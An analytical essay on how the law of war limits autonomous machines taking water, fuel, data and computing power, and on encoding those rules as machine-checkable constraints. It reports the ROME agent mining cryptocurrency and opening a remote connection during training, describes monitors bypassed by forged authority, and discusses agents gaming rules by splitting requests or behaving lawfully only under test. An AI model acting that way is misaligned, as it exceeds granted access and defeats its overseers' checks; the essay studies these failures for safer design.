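Some of the other environmental rules are not limited to attacks. Kaelin, Pellaton and Kebebew emphasise in *Water and survival in war* (2026) that the ban on widespread, long-term and severe damage covers all methods and means of warfare. It is debatable whether collecting supplies is a "method of warfare". The ICRC's commentary gives some support for a broad reading, because it excludes normal damage from troop movements on the ground that the damage is not severe enough, not that moving troops falls outside the rule. A cautious designer should assume that the ban covers large-scale extraction.

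The ban on unnecessary destruction clearly applies to felling a tree. It is harder to apply to drawing water, because a well that refills overnight has not been destroyed. The case for calling pumping destruction would be much stronger if it permanently ruined the groundwater by drawing in salt water.

According to the ICRC, a party uses the destruction of the environment as a weapon only if it acts with the specific purpose of destroying the environment. A robot gathering supplies would not normally meet that condition, however careless its operators were. The most important limits on ordinary takings are therefore the protection of objects civilians need to survive and the duty of constant care.

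### Food and water under Article 54

Article 54(2) of Additional Protocol I makes it unlawful to "attack, destroy, remove or render useless" objects indispensable to civilians' survival. Its examples include food, farmland, crops, livestock, drinking water supplies and irrigation works. Article 14 of Additional Protocol II contains a similar rule for civil wars. The Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission found that Ethiopia had violated Article 54 by bombing the Harsile reservoir in 1999 and 2000, and that the provision was already customary international law at the time.

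The word "remove" means that the rule covers extraction. A machine could also render a water supply useless without taking any water. Kaelin and colleagues explain that one missing chemical or failed pump can disable a whole network. A robot that siphoned diesel from a pumping station's generator might leave a town without water, and one that lowered an oily hose into a well could make the water undrinkable.

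However, Article 54(2) applies only when someone acts "for the specific purpose of denying" civilians or the enemy the sustenance these objects provide. When they ratified the Protocol, the United Kingdom and France stated that the provision did not cover attacks without that purpose. On this reading, a commander who sent robots to drain a well so that the villagers would leave would violate Article 54, but probably would not if the purpose were to supply troops, even though the villagers would lose the same water.

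The British and French reading follows the treaty's words closely. But the ICRC's study found that most military manuals, and much of the national legislation that makes violations an offence, prohibit attacks on these objects without requiring such a purpose, which is evidence that the customary rule is wider than the treaty. The wider rule also needs a limit, because the Fourth Geneva Convention expressly lets an occupier requisition some food, and every requisition removes something. The best way to reconcile the two is to consider how much would be left, since a sack of grain may be indispensable to survival if it is the last in a village but not if it comes from a full warehouse.

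This approach also works better in software, which can estimate remaining supplies but cannot judge a commander's purpose. The constraint layer would block any taking that would leave civilians without enough to survive, regardless of its purpose. This would sometimes be stricter than the British reading of Article 54. It would also make the people responsible safer from prosecution, because if they kept pumping after learning that a village had run dry, a prosecutor could cite that as evidence that they meant to deprive it of water. Intentionally starving civilians as a method of warfare, which can include depriving them of drinking water, is a war crime.

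Article 54 has two exceptions. An army may act against food or water that has become a military objective, for example because only enemy soldiers use it, unless it expects this to starve civilians or force them to move. A state may also destroy or remove supplies in territory it controls within its own borders to resist an invasion, if imperative military necessity requires it. The ICRC doubts that this "scorched earth" exception extends to civil wars. Neither exception is suitable for a machine to apply by itself, so a senior commander with legal advice should decide whether to rely on one.

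### Constant care and the occupier's duties

Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects in all military operations. The ICRC confirms that this duty covers operations other than attacks. Unlike Article 54, it does not depend on the army's purpose, so it applies even when the only aim is to refuel a robot or give soldiers something to drink.

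Rule 44 also requires the army to take feasible precautions against incidental environmental damage. Many states interpret "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations. According to the ICRC's commentary, armies must also actively look for reasonably available information. Before sending machines to a well, an army should therefore find out how much water it yields, who depends on it and whether there is another source. If nobody knows how fast the groundwater refills, the army has a reason to pump less.

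These duties require diligence but do not specify how much water an army must leave behind. A commander under fire may have few practicable alternatives, but an army collecting supplies often has more, such as sending a tanker, spreading demand over several wells or postponing the mission. An army with such an option will find it hard to argue that it took constant care when it drained a village's only well.

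Military robots can endanger a well even if they take very little water, because a queue of them is a legitimate target and an attack on it could destroy the pump. Parties to a conflict must, as far as feasible, avoid placing military objectives near water systems. A robot that supplies itself should therefore collect water quickly and park elsewhere, or use a source away from homes.

In occupied territory, the army must also ensure food and medical supplies and, under Article 56 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, maintain public health and hygiene. Kaelin and colleagues interpret the occupier's duties to cover the necessities of life in general, citing an October 2025 advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. An occupier whose machines exhausted a well would then have to supply the residents some other way, which could cost more than bringing its own water for the machines.

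### Protected zones in the 2022 Principles

The International Law Commission's 2022 principles on the environment and armed conflict mostly support the rules above. Principle 13 requires respect for the environment under applicable international law and repeats the ban on widespread, long-term and severe damage. Principle 14 applies the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to the environment. Its proportionality rule, like the customary one, covers attacks, so it does little to limit pumping.

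Principle 4, which may be more useful to designers, recommends that states designate areas of environmental importance as protected zones. Principle 18 protects those zones from attack. Extraction is not usually an attack, so the agreement or national law that creates a zone would also need to exclude military supply machines or forbid them to take anything there.

The ICRC recommends demilitarised zones, which would exclude soldiers and military equipment altogether, and suggests groundwater reserves and the habitats of endangered species as candidates. The parties to a conflict can create these zones by agreement, but the law of war does not automatically give natural areas this status. Governments have been slow to act. The ICRC invited states to make a pledge on the subject in 2019, and its Guidelines mention one that did, Burkina Faso.

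A zone's boundary is much easier to encode than "due regard", because a robot can compare its position with a map. Armies could use the World Heritage List and conservation databases to list places where machines may not cut, dig or pump, without waiting for an agreement with the enemy.

### When many small takings drain a source

Most rules on the conduct of hostilities were written with individual attacks in mind. Kaelin and colleagues write that armies tend to assess each strike in isolation and overlook the combined effect on a water system. A network may survive each incident but deteriorate until it can no longer recover. They argue for taking this cumulative harm into account, but add that commanders should not have to assess operations beyond their control or knowledge.

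The same problem arises with extraction, but that caveat gives the army less of an excuse here, because an army that operates a fleet controls its machines and can know what each one takes.

A hypothetical well yields 10,000 litres a day for a village of 400 people. Humanitarian planners might allow 15 litres per person per day, so the villagers need 6,000 litres. That leaves 4,000 litres, before subtracting water for livestock, crops and a drought reserve.

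An army lets each of its robots take up to 500 litres a day. One robot could take this much, 5 per cent of the well's yield, without leaving people short. But ten robots would take 5,000 litres, leaving the villagers 12.5 litres each and nothing for their animals or crops, even though every robot had kept to its limit. Jernigan puts a Marine's drinking water at three gallons a day, so the robots' share would supply about 440 Marines, slightly more people than live in the village.

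The army therefore needs a limit for the well as well as for each robot:

*water available to the army = yield − people's needs − livestock − crops − drought reserve − water already taken by others*

Suppose the animals drink 1,500 litres, the crops need 1,000 and the village holds back 500 for drought. That leaves 1,000 litres, enough for two robots. If soldiers fill their bottles or a contractor fills a truck at the same well, that water has to come out of the remaining 1,000 litres.

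The limit also has to change with conditions. The table shows what would be left after meeting people's needs at 15 litres each, before counting livestock, crops and the reserve:

| Situation | Daily yield | People's needs | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 10,000 litres | 6,000 litres | 4,000 litres |
| 100 displaced people arrive | 10,000 litres | 7,500 litres | 2,500 litres |
| The yield falls by 30 per cent | 7,000 litres | 6,000 litres | 1,000 litres |
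| Both happen | 7,000 litres | 7,500 litres | 500 litres short |

In the last case, the army should take nothing, and an occupier would have to help make up the shortage. A robot relying on last month's figures might still take its 500 litres.

The 15-litre figure is a planning assumption; neither Article 54 nor the duty of constant care specifies an amount of water. Leaving each person 14 litres for one day would not automatically be unlawful, and even 16 could be too little if the village had a clinic or a cholera outbreak. A commander should set the figure with advice from water engineers and the people who use the well, and record the reasons for it.

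A daily total can also hide harm. If the robots pump at dawn, when families come for water, people may find the well dry for hours or stay away for fear of the machines. Kaelin and colleagues point out that women who must travel farther for water through insecure areas face greater danger. The army could reduce that risk by letting its machines pump only at night, after the villagers have filled their containers, and only while the water stays above a set level.

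## Taking data, computing power and network access

A software agent can sometimes use digital resources without depriving their owner of them. It can copy a map and leave the owner's copy untouched, or run calculations on a server that would otherwise have stood idle. The Hague Regulations of 1907 protect physical property, which an army usually cannot use without depriving the owner of it. When a robot pumps a litre of water from a village well, for example, the village has a litre less. To apply the regulations to software, lawyers first have to decide what counts as property and what counts as taking it.

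### The ROME incident

An AI agent called ROME took computing power during a civilian research project, an incident its developers described in *Let It Flow* (2025). ROME writes software and carries out other multi-step tasks on computers. The developers, who used Alibaba Cloud servers, were training it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

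Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. These included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations in return for digital coins. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with the agent's activity logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the researchers found in the logs that the agent had started the actions that caused it.

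The agent had diverted processors from its training to cryptocurrency mining. In one instance it had also opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. It had not been prompted to do either, and the tasks required neither action.

The researchers called these actions "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning. An instrumental action is a means to some other goal, and extra computing power or money would help with many goals. Their account is strong evidence that the agent mined cryptocurrency but weaker evidence of why, because the explanation is an inference from the logs and the account describes no experiment that isolated the cause. It also gives no figures for how often the agent mined or what it earned.

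One civilian training project also cannot show how often military systems would behave this way. ROME was still in training, and its test environment let traffic out to the internet, which a closed military network might not. The case shows that an agent can start using a resource for a purpose nobody gave it. It does not show an agent taking over a stranger's servers, because ROME mined on hardware its developers had set aside for it. ROME did not ask for permission to mine, so a check triggered only by such a request would have missed it.

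### Cyber pillage

Greulich and Jensen define cyber pillage as ordinary pillage carried out by cyber means. Almost anyone can commit it, including soldiers, members of armed groups, criminals and companies. In one of their examples, a company that guards military supplies uses cyber tools to redirect a local business's shipments to its own supply points. A state may also have to pay compensation for pillage by outside groups acting on its instructions or under its control.

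Jensen returned to the subject with Laurie Blank in a chapter of *The Rights to Privacy and Data Protection in Armed Conflict* (2022), published by the CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn. They concluded that a uniformed cyber operator, a civilian intelligence employee and a government contractor could all be guilty of pillage. The operators of a military software agent might well include all three.

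Greulich and Jensen treat private use as the central element of pillage. Digital property complicates this element because people can use the same item for official and private purposes at once. An occupying army could requisition a private utility's staff records to help run the utility. If a soldier then sold those records to a data vendor, the sale would be pillage, even if the army still had its own copy. An agent that takes data or computing power only for its mission has no private purpose, so the taking probably falls outside the International Criminal Court's definition of pillage, as siphoning diesel for a patrol does.

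The owner need not know about the taking. Greulich and Jensen also count mass theft of trade secrets as a taking "even if only digital copies of data were stolen".

Their last element, an armed conflict, excludes most cyber theft. Two US Army scholars had written that China "pillaged" American companies' intellectual property over decades. Greulich and Jensen replied that no court has charged anyone with pillage outside an armed conflict. They also warned that a wider definition would let victim states respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts meant to make an offending state comply with the law. This could escalate disputes. They believe states keep the definition narrow partly for this reason, but cite no government that has said so.

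### Whether data is property

In the Tallinn Manual, a group of experts gives its view of how international law applies to cyber operations. The manual does not bind states. The first edition was CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013), and Tallinn Manual 2.0 followed in 2017. Jensen was one of the experts, so his publications are not independent support for it.

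Rule 149 of the second edition applies the usual rules on property under occupation to computers and memory devices, so an occupier may confiscate state-owned ones but only requisition private ones. The experts allowed requisitions for administering the territory as well as for the occupying forces. This goes further than Article 52 of the Hague Regulations, which mentions only the needs of the army.

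A majority of the experts decided that data, strictly speaking, is not property, though an occupier may still use the enemy state's data in its operations. A minority thought data could be property. The majority also decided that data is not an "object" under Rule 100, because it is intangible. This second decision affects what an army may attack, since armies may not attack civilian objects, while the decision about property affects what an army may take.

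Critics of the majority view point out that people can alter and destroy data, as they can other objects. If civilian data is not an object, the ban on attacking civilian objects does not stop an army from deleting it. A minority of the experts would protect at least data essential to civilians' well-being, and the ICRC argues that medical facilities' data has specific protection.

National courts have disagreed about whether data can be property. English and Canadian courts declined to treat information as property, but New Zealand's Supreme Court held in *Dixon v R* that digital files are property because they can be identified, have a value and can be transferred. Rulings like *Dixon* weaken the argument that intangible things cannot be property under the law of war, though they do not decide what property means in that law.

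States have published more views on whether data is an object under the law of war than on whether it is property. In *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, Biggio and Kastelic (2026) counted 36 states that had published positions on international law in cyberspace by the end of 2025. Of these, 32 covered the law of war. Some take the restrictive view that only operations that cause physical harm are attacks and that data is generally not an object. Others take the expansive view that disabling a system can be an attack and that essential civilian data is protected. A third group wants further study. A UN working group finished in 2025 without settling how the law of war applies in cyberspace, and a permanent successor began work in 2026.

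In 2022, Blank and Jensen found no consensus among states on whether data is property. They applied the law as if it already were or soon would be, which is a cautious assumption for designers too.

### What the owner loses

The effect on the owner helps to determine which rule applies. The table applies the general property rules to a private owner in occupied territory:

| Act | What the owner loses | Rule that applies |
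|---|---|---|
| Copying data | Secrecy and exclusive control, but not the data | Property rules if data is property; privacy law in either case |
| Locking the owner out | Use of the system or data | Requisition with payment; rules on attack under some states' views |
| Consuming computing time | Capacity, electricity and sometimes money | Requisition of a service with payment |
| Moving money | The whole sum | Ban on confiscation; levies only on a commander-in-chief's written order |

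### Copying data

Blank and Jensen think the purpose of the ban on pillage strongly suggests that it covers copying data. This is more convincing for a trade secret, which can lose much of its value when copied because that value depends on secrecy, than for a city's sewer plans. Copying the plans may cause their owner no loss, although Blank and Jensen note that both attackers and defenders would want them.

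The International Criminal Court's elements also require an intent to deprive the owner of the property. Greulich and Jensen do not explain how someone who copies data but leaves the original in place meets that requirement. Prosecutors could argue that the person meant to deprive the owner of exclusive control, but judges who interpret the definitions of crimes strictly might reject this.

If data is not property, the Hague rules on property neither forbid nor authorise copying it. Human rights law would still apply. In another chapter of the same book, Tal Mimran and Yuval Shany explain that the law of war gives privacy very limited protection, but that Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with it. National security can be a legitimate reason to interfere, but an army would struggle to justify having an agent copy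 a whole town's phone records to find out who sold diesel.

### Locking the owner out

An agent could take over a server without anyone touching the machine. Most of the experts behind CCDCOE's 2013 manual accepted that an occupier can requisition property "virtually" if the occupier can use it and the owner cannot. A minority thought the occupier must physically possess it. Under either view, a secret takeover would not meet the conditions of Article 52 unless the local commander had authorised it and the owner received payment or a receipt.

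Outside occupied territory, the necessity test in Article 23(g) of the Hague Regulations applies instead. Gary Corn explained in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2022) that an army might need to use property itself or to deny it to the enemy, but that requisition is not a valid way to deny it. An agent that locked a server only to keep the enemy off it would therefore need to satisfy the necessity test, even in occupied territory.

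Corn was responding to a single report that Russian troops near Kyiv had seized civilians' phones and laptops. He doubted that the troops could easily have converted the devices to military use, because passwords and encryption protected them. An occupier may seize "equipment for sending news", but the Tallinn experts did not count every phone as such equipment. They limited the power to equipment that journalists use and news organisations operate.

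Under the expansive view that Biggio and Kastelic describe, locking a civilian company out of its server might count as an attack on a civilian object, which is unlawful. It would not be an attack under the restrictive view, because it causes no physical harm. Corn's definition would probably exclude it too, since he requires a violent act aimed at harming the adversary.

### Consuming computing time and bandwidth

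Suppose a company in occupied territory has 100 processors and normally uses 60. An agent that uses another 30 does not displace any of the company's work. But when the company needs 90 at the end of the month, it is 20 short. Even in a quiet week, the company pays for the extra electricity, and if it rents its servers by the hour, it may also pay for the agent's use. ROME's developers listed higher operating costs among the harms of the mining.

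Computing time by itself may not count as property, so a charge of pillage would be difficult. Light use might not count as a virtual requisition of the server either, because the owner can still use it. The closest fit is requisition of a service, which Article 52 also covers. The 2013 manual gives the example of demanding internet access from a private provider. A commander could likewise demand a fixed amount of computing time and pay for it. An agent that slipped onto the server unnoticed would have made no demand, so it could not rely on this power.

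An occupier may not make residents work against their own country. The Tallinn experts applied this ban to maintaining computer networks that the occupier uses for military operations. It could apply, for example, if the occupier made a local company's technicians keep a server running for its army's targeting software.

State-owned servers are easier to use lawfully. An occupier may take movable ones for military operations. Equipment that cannot be removed without substantially damaging the building counts as immovable, so the occupier may use it under the rule of usufruct, which requires preserving its substance. Running calculations on spare capacity would normally meet that requirement. But the occupier must also, as far as feasible, keep essential computer systems working, such as those that control electricity, water purification and sewage. An agent should stay off those systems even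 when they have spare capacity, because a fault could cut off a town's water.

### Moving money

An agent that transfers money out of an account deprives the owner of the full amount transferred. Requisition covers only goods and services, so it does not authorise the transfer, and an agent could not order a levy of money. It therefore could not draw on a resident's account even to pay another resident for lawfully requisitioned diesel. Article 53 does let the occupier take the occupied state's own funds.

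The majority view that data cannot be property works poorly for cryptocurrency. A bank balance can be property under this view because it is a debt the bank owes its customer, but a cryptocurrency balance may exist only as data. An army could therefore empty a civilian's digital wallet without taking any property, which would defeat the purpose of Article 46. New Zealand's test more sensibly treats the coins as property because they are identifiable, valuable and transferable.

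Cryptocurrency mining creates new coins rather than taking existing ones. But if a military agent mined on a civilian company's servers, it would take the company's computing time and electricity, and the rules on taking those would apply.

### Servers in neutral states

An occupier has powers over property only in the territory it occupies, and the Tallinn experts found no legal notion of occupying cyberspace. But an agent can reach computers far outside that territory, including in neutral states, meaning those not taking part in an international armed conflict.

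According to the 2013 manual, computers on neutral territory are neutral even if they belong to the enemy or its citizens. An occupying force might be able to requisition an enemy company's server in an occupied city, but not one the company keeps in a neutral country. Parties to the conflict may not remotely take control of neutral computers and use them for military operations. This rule also covers operations other than attacks, so it would probably prohibit using the computers' spare capacity to plan a supply route.

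Armies may send messages over the public internet even when the data passes through neutral countries. Most of the experts based this on a 1907 rule that neutral states need not stop warring parties from using telegraph and telephone cables. Renting processors from a willing cloud company in a neutral country is a harder case because, although this is a purchase rather than a taking, a neutral state may not knowingly let a warring party use computers on its territory for military purposes. It is unclear whether the exception for public networks extends to rented computing power.

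Under Article 54 of the Hague Regulations, an occupier may seize or destroy undersea cables that connect occupied and neutral territory only in cases of absolute necessity, and must pay compensation.

Misusing a neutral server could also endanger it. If the neutral state did not stop the misuse, the enemy might be entitled to disable the server. The misuse would have to give the side responsible a meaningful military advantage and immediately threaten the enemy's security, and the enemy would have to have no feasible alternative. The enemy would normally have to warn the neutral state first.

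An agent may not know which country a server is in, since cloud companies can spread work across several. The Tallinn experts recognised that the sender of an email cannot necessarily control its route. Lack of control is a weaker excuse for an agent that chooses which computer to run on. If the agent cannot establish the server's country, it cannot know whether any power of requisition applies, and it should not use the server without the owner's consent.

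## Writing the rules as constraints a machine can check

Lawyers and engineers have to write these rules as a specification before a constraint layer can apply them. The specification states which facts the layer needs, how it combines them, and what it does when one is missing.

### The facts behind a request

Suppose a machine asks the constraint layer for permission to take a stated amount from a stated source for a stated use. The layer needs seven inputs to judge the request:

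| Input | Example | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of conflict | International | Legal adviser |
| Status of the territory | Occupied by the machine's own state | Headquarters, on legal advice |
| Owner | Town council | Registers, documents and markings |
| Type of object | Diesel in a storage tank | Sensors and labels |
| Need | 150 litres for a road patrol in the district | Mission orders and fuel gauge |
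| Authority held | Signed order with an area, a limit and an end date | Local commander |
| Civilian demand | 800 litres before the next delivery | Local officials and engineers |

Every input also needs an "unknown" option, a record of its source and an expiry date. If the owner field allows only "military" or "civilian", the software has to assign an unmarked drum to one of them without evidence. A legal adviser's finding that a district is occupied may hold for months, but an estimate of how much diesel a village needs can be out of date within a day.

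The software that plans the mission should be able to read these entries but not change them. A planner with write access could relabel a town's fuel as the enemy army's and then submit a request that passes every check.

### Prohibitions, permissions and duties

Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat the law of war as a set of prohibitions, permissions and obligations. Engineers can express these in deontic logic, a formal language for what is forbidden, allowed or required. The paper is about weapons, but the rules on taking divide in much the same way:

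| Kind of rule | Examples | What the constraint layer does |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Taking fuel from a hospital; diverting relief supplies; leaving civilians without enough to survive | Refuses, whatever the mission is worth |
| Conditional permission | Requisition; seizure; booty of war; usufruct; purchase from a willing seller | Permits if all the conditions of at least one permission hold |
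| Duty after a taking | Paying the owner; returning a seized truck | Opens a task for a named officer, with a deadline |

Pillage needs no entry of its own, because a layer that refuses every taking without a legal basis already blocks it.

Duties are hard to check because they concern the future. When a robot connects its hose, nobody knows yet whether the army will pay. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-checking monitor for AI agents that do military staff work. The monitor handles rules about past events and the present situation, but it cannot express a future obligation such as getting a casualty to a surgical facility.

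An army can divide the duty to pay into two parts. Before the system takes anything, the layer checks that it can issue a receipt and that a paying office has accepted responsibility for the order. Afterwards, a separate program keeps the debt open until the office reports that it has paid.

### A formal rule for requisition

The conditions for requisitioning fuel in occupied territory fit on one line:

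*Permit(x) = O ∧ P ∧ N ∧ A ∧ R ∧ ¬H ∧ (u + q ≤ m) ∧ (s − q ≥ c)*

The letter *x* stands for the request, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", ≤ means "is at most" and ≥ means "is at least". Of the other letters, capitals are statements that can be true, false or unknown, and small letters are amounts in litres.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *O* | The machine's own state occupies the place where the fuel is |
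| *P* | The fuel is private or municipal property |
| *N* | The fuel will serve the needs of the army of occupation |
| *A* | A valid order from the local commander covers this machine, source, fuel and date |
| *R* | The army can pay cash, or give a receipt that a named office will pay |
| *H* | The fuel belongs to a medical site or a relief consignment |
| *q* | Amount requested |
| *u* | Amount the army has already taken under the order |
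| *m* | Maximum the order allows |
| *s* | Amount the source holds now |
| *c* | Amount civilians will need from the source before its next delivery |

The constraint has no separate term for the kind of conflict. Occupation arises only in international armed conflict, so *O* covers it. The maximum *m* represents the legal condition that requisitions be in proportion to the country's resources, and the commander has to set it to account for what the whole fleet takes.

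Two requests can each pass and still break the limit together. Suppose an order allows 300 litres. Two robots check the total at noon, find that nobody has taken anything, and request 200 litres each. Both requests pass, and the army takes 400 litres. The layer therefore has to add the requested amount *q* to the running total *u* when it grants permission, before pumping starts. Robots that may lose contact need fixed shares in advance, such as 150 litres each.

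Kwik, Zurek and van Engers wrote comparable formulas for targeting in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*. Under their proportionality rule, an attack is legal if *IH/MA ≤ p*, where *IH* is the expected incidental harm to civilians, *MA* is the military advantage and *p* is the highest acceptable ratio. They concede that both quantities are complex to measure. A limit in litres is easier to check because a meter can measure the amount used.

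Under their formula, a more valuable target can justify more harm, as proportionality allows in attacks. The conditions for requisition contain no such trade-off, so a vital mission and a routine one get the same answer if both serve the occupation.

### Permit, refuse or refer to a person

Because a condition can be unknown as well as true or false, the layer needs three results:

- **Permit** if every condition is true.
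- **Refuse** if any condition is false.
- **Refer to a person** if no condition is false but at least one is unknown.

A missing order should be an exception. *A* is then false, but the local commander can make it true by signing an order, so the layer should refer the request if no other condition is false. If the army has decided that its machines never take anything from medical sites, the layer should refuse a request for hospital fuel without referring it.

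The system should not return "permit" when facts are missing, because the law protects the owner unless the army has a legal basis for taking the property. A permissive default would also let a robot with a broken camera take fuel that one with a working camera would have to leave after reading the hospital's name on the tank.

Software can end up with a permissive default that nobody chose. In Kekatos and colleagues' monitor, any statement about an object's location counts as false if no location is recorded. A record that does not exist yet therefore cannot break a rule about where records may go, which is sensible for their purpose. If engineers applied the same convention to *H* and nobody knew whether a tank belonged to a hospital, the software would treat it as not belonging to one, and the request could pass.

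Permissions also have to combine differently from prohibitions. One satisfied permission is enough, provided that no prohibition applies. For example, diesel in a captured enemy truck fails the requisition rule because it is not private property, but the army can take it as booty of war. If no permission is satisfied but one still might be, the layer refers the request. The monitor described by Kekatos and colleagues returns the most severe verdict from all its checks, which suits prohibitions but would block the request for the truck's diesel.

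Their monitor also treats a rule as satisfied when the situation it covers has not arisen. This would be dangerous for a requisition rule that covers only occupied territory. Everywhere else, the rule would count as satisfied, and software that treated "satisfied" as "permitted" would let robots requisition goods where the army has no power to do so.

A referral needs a time limit, after which the request ends in refusal.

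### Why a penalty is weaker than a prohibition

Engineers could instead leave the choice to the planner and deduct points for unlawful takings. Suppose a planner gains 500 points for completing a mission and loses 100 for an unlawful taking. It has run short of fuel, and the only diesel nearby is in a hospital's tank. Taking it yields 500 − 100 = 400 points and stopping yields 0, so the planner takes the diesel. It is working as designed, because the designers set the penalty for breaking the law lower than the reward for completing the mission.

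A higher penalty helps only while the mission is worth less than the penalty and the planner is fairly sure that the taking is unlawful:

| Mission value | Penalty | Chance that the taking is unlawful | Expected score for taking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 100% | 400 | Take |
| 500 | 600 | 100% | −100 | Stop |
| 900 | 600 | 100% | 300 | Take |
| 500 | 600 | 50% | 200 | Take |

When the planner is unsure who owns the fuel, it discounts the penalty, so it has a reason not to find out.

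An enormous penalty would make the planner too cautious. If the penalty is a million points, even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a taking is unlawful carries an expected penalty of 1,000 points. The planner would then leave a captured enemy truck untouched because of a slight doubt, and designers would be tempted to lower the penalty until the robots became useful again.

Let *V(a)* be the mission value of an action *a*, let *U(a)* be 1 if the action is unlawful and 0 otherwise, and let *k* be the penalty. A planner with a penalty chooses the action with the highest *V(a) − k × U(a)*, while a planner under a prohibition considers only actions for which *U(a)* = 0 and chooses the one with the highest *V(a)*. In practice, before the planner compares scores, the layer removes every taking it has not permitted. Points are still useful for choosing between lawful options, for example to make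 the planner prefer taking fuel from a large merchant to taking it from a village's only pump.

A prohibition works only on actions that the layer can stop. ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency during its training, never asked for permission. If training deducts points each time the layer refuses a request, an agent may learn to bypass the check as well as to avoid unlawful takings. The layer therefore has to control the pump valve, payment account or network connection directly, so that the agent can take nothing without a permit.

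### Rule-based designs

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, led an early and influential design for weapons. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) placed a checking component between a robot's control software and the hardware that carries out its commands. They named it after the governor that keeps a steam engine within its limits.

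The ethical governor stored each rule with its type, its origin, a plain description and a logical formula. It kept rules from the law of war in long-term memory, and changing them required "two-key" permission. It kept rules of engagement, a military's own orders on the use of force, in short-term memory because they vary between missions.

When the robot proposed to fire, the governor converted sensor data and mission information into statements such as "target is in proximity to a cultural landmark". It then checked every prohibition. If none applied, it checked whether the rules of engagement required an attack. If they did, it searched for a weapon and release point that would keep civilian harm acceptably low. If any step failed, it suppressed the attack and reported the rule responsible to the planning software.

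The researchers demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack. In another, it found a convoy near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

These scenarios show that the logic can run, but the simulation assumed the drone could identify its targets accurately. The governor also used a table that allowed more civilian harm as military necessity rose from 1 to 5, and the researchers called its values purely hypothetical. A layer for takings could reuse the two-key lock and the stated reasons, but not that table, because the ban on pillage has no exception for necessity. The layer would also need rules that permit an action without requiring it, because the law of war lets armies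 take some things, and the governor's rules were all either prohibitions or obligations to fire.

Kekatos and colleagues' monitor is more recent and closer to supply work. It sits between an AI agent and the agent's software tools, and checks where things are, what happened earlier and what documents contain. Before each action, it applies the action to a copy of its model of the world, checks for violations, and then commits or discards the action.

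Checking history matters because each step in a violation may look harmless. In one of their examples, an agent declares a convoy humanitarian to gain access to a protected corridor, and someone later changes the load. A taking can happen the same way. A robot might accept custody of an unclaimed drum, a maintenance program might relabel the diesel from "stored" to "available", and another robot might burn it. A monitor that checked only the final step would register only an army robot using army stock.

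They tested the monitor in simulations of medical evacuation and of military supply under threat, using nine attacks and nine harmless sequences in each. All the attacks succeeded without the monitor, but none did when it used all three kinds of check and a cautious setting, and it blocked no harmless sequence. In a separate experiment, about four in five missions with a refusal still reached a lawful outcome.

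The results support combining the checks, since each check alone and every pair let a substantial share of attacks through. They are weaker evidence about performance in the field, because the researchers designed the scenarios themselves and their document check only looked for listed words. The researchers also found two ways past the monitor. Some tools could move records without triggering the location check, and a forged authority satisfied a rule that required a real one. For requisition, a forged order would make *A* true, so the layer should verify the commander's digital signature.

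*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes pairing each paragraph of a military order with a fixed rule that states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice required. The system can allow an act, deny it or escalate it to a person. A chip inside the machine applies the rules even without a radio link, and authority lapses at limits set in the mission plan. The paper uses a fictional search-and-rescue drone as its example and lists testing as future work.

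The pairing suits requisition because a lawyer could compare each sentence of a commander's standing order directly with the values of *A* and *m*.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach to social, legal and ethical rules in civilian machines. It keeps enforcement separate from the software that adapts the machine's behaviour, so engineers can develop the two independently.

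### Language models and law-following AI

Language models can read the Hague Regulations, a commander's order and a delivery note without anyone translating them into formulas. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* that this undermines much of the older scholarship, which assumed engineers would hard-code a small set of legal rules. They propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially in government, should refuse to act illegally for the people they serve. They call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". They would also impose legal duties on the agents themselves.

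Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) explains why the case is strongest for governments. Immunity rules and the prospect of pardons make it hard to punish officials afterwards, and an AI agent does not fear prison. The same difficulty arises with an army in occupied territory, since a farmer whose diesel it has taken has little hope of suing it.

Models' legal knowledge is no longer the main obstacle. According to Lawfare, OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in spring 2025, whereas GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022. Newer models are stronger. But exam questions supply the facts, while a robot beside an unmarked drum of diesel may be unable to determine who owns it, even with perfect legal knowledge.

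Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can make agents obey the law reliably. In her view, O'Keefe and colleagues give no technical reason why law should be easier to instil than human values. She warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully during tests and differently once supervision weakens.

She also distinguishes the letter of the law from its spirit. An agent that follows only the wording may find the nearest action that satisfies it. If an order capped each requisition at 200 litres, for example, the agent could submit three requests to get more. To follow the spirit, the agent has to work out what the rule is for, which brings back the disputes about values that law was supposed to avoid.

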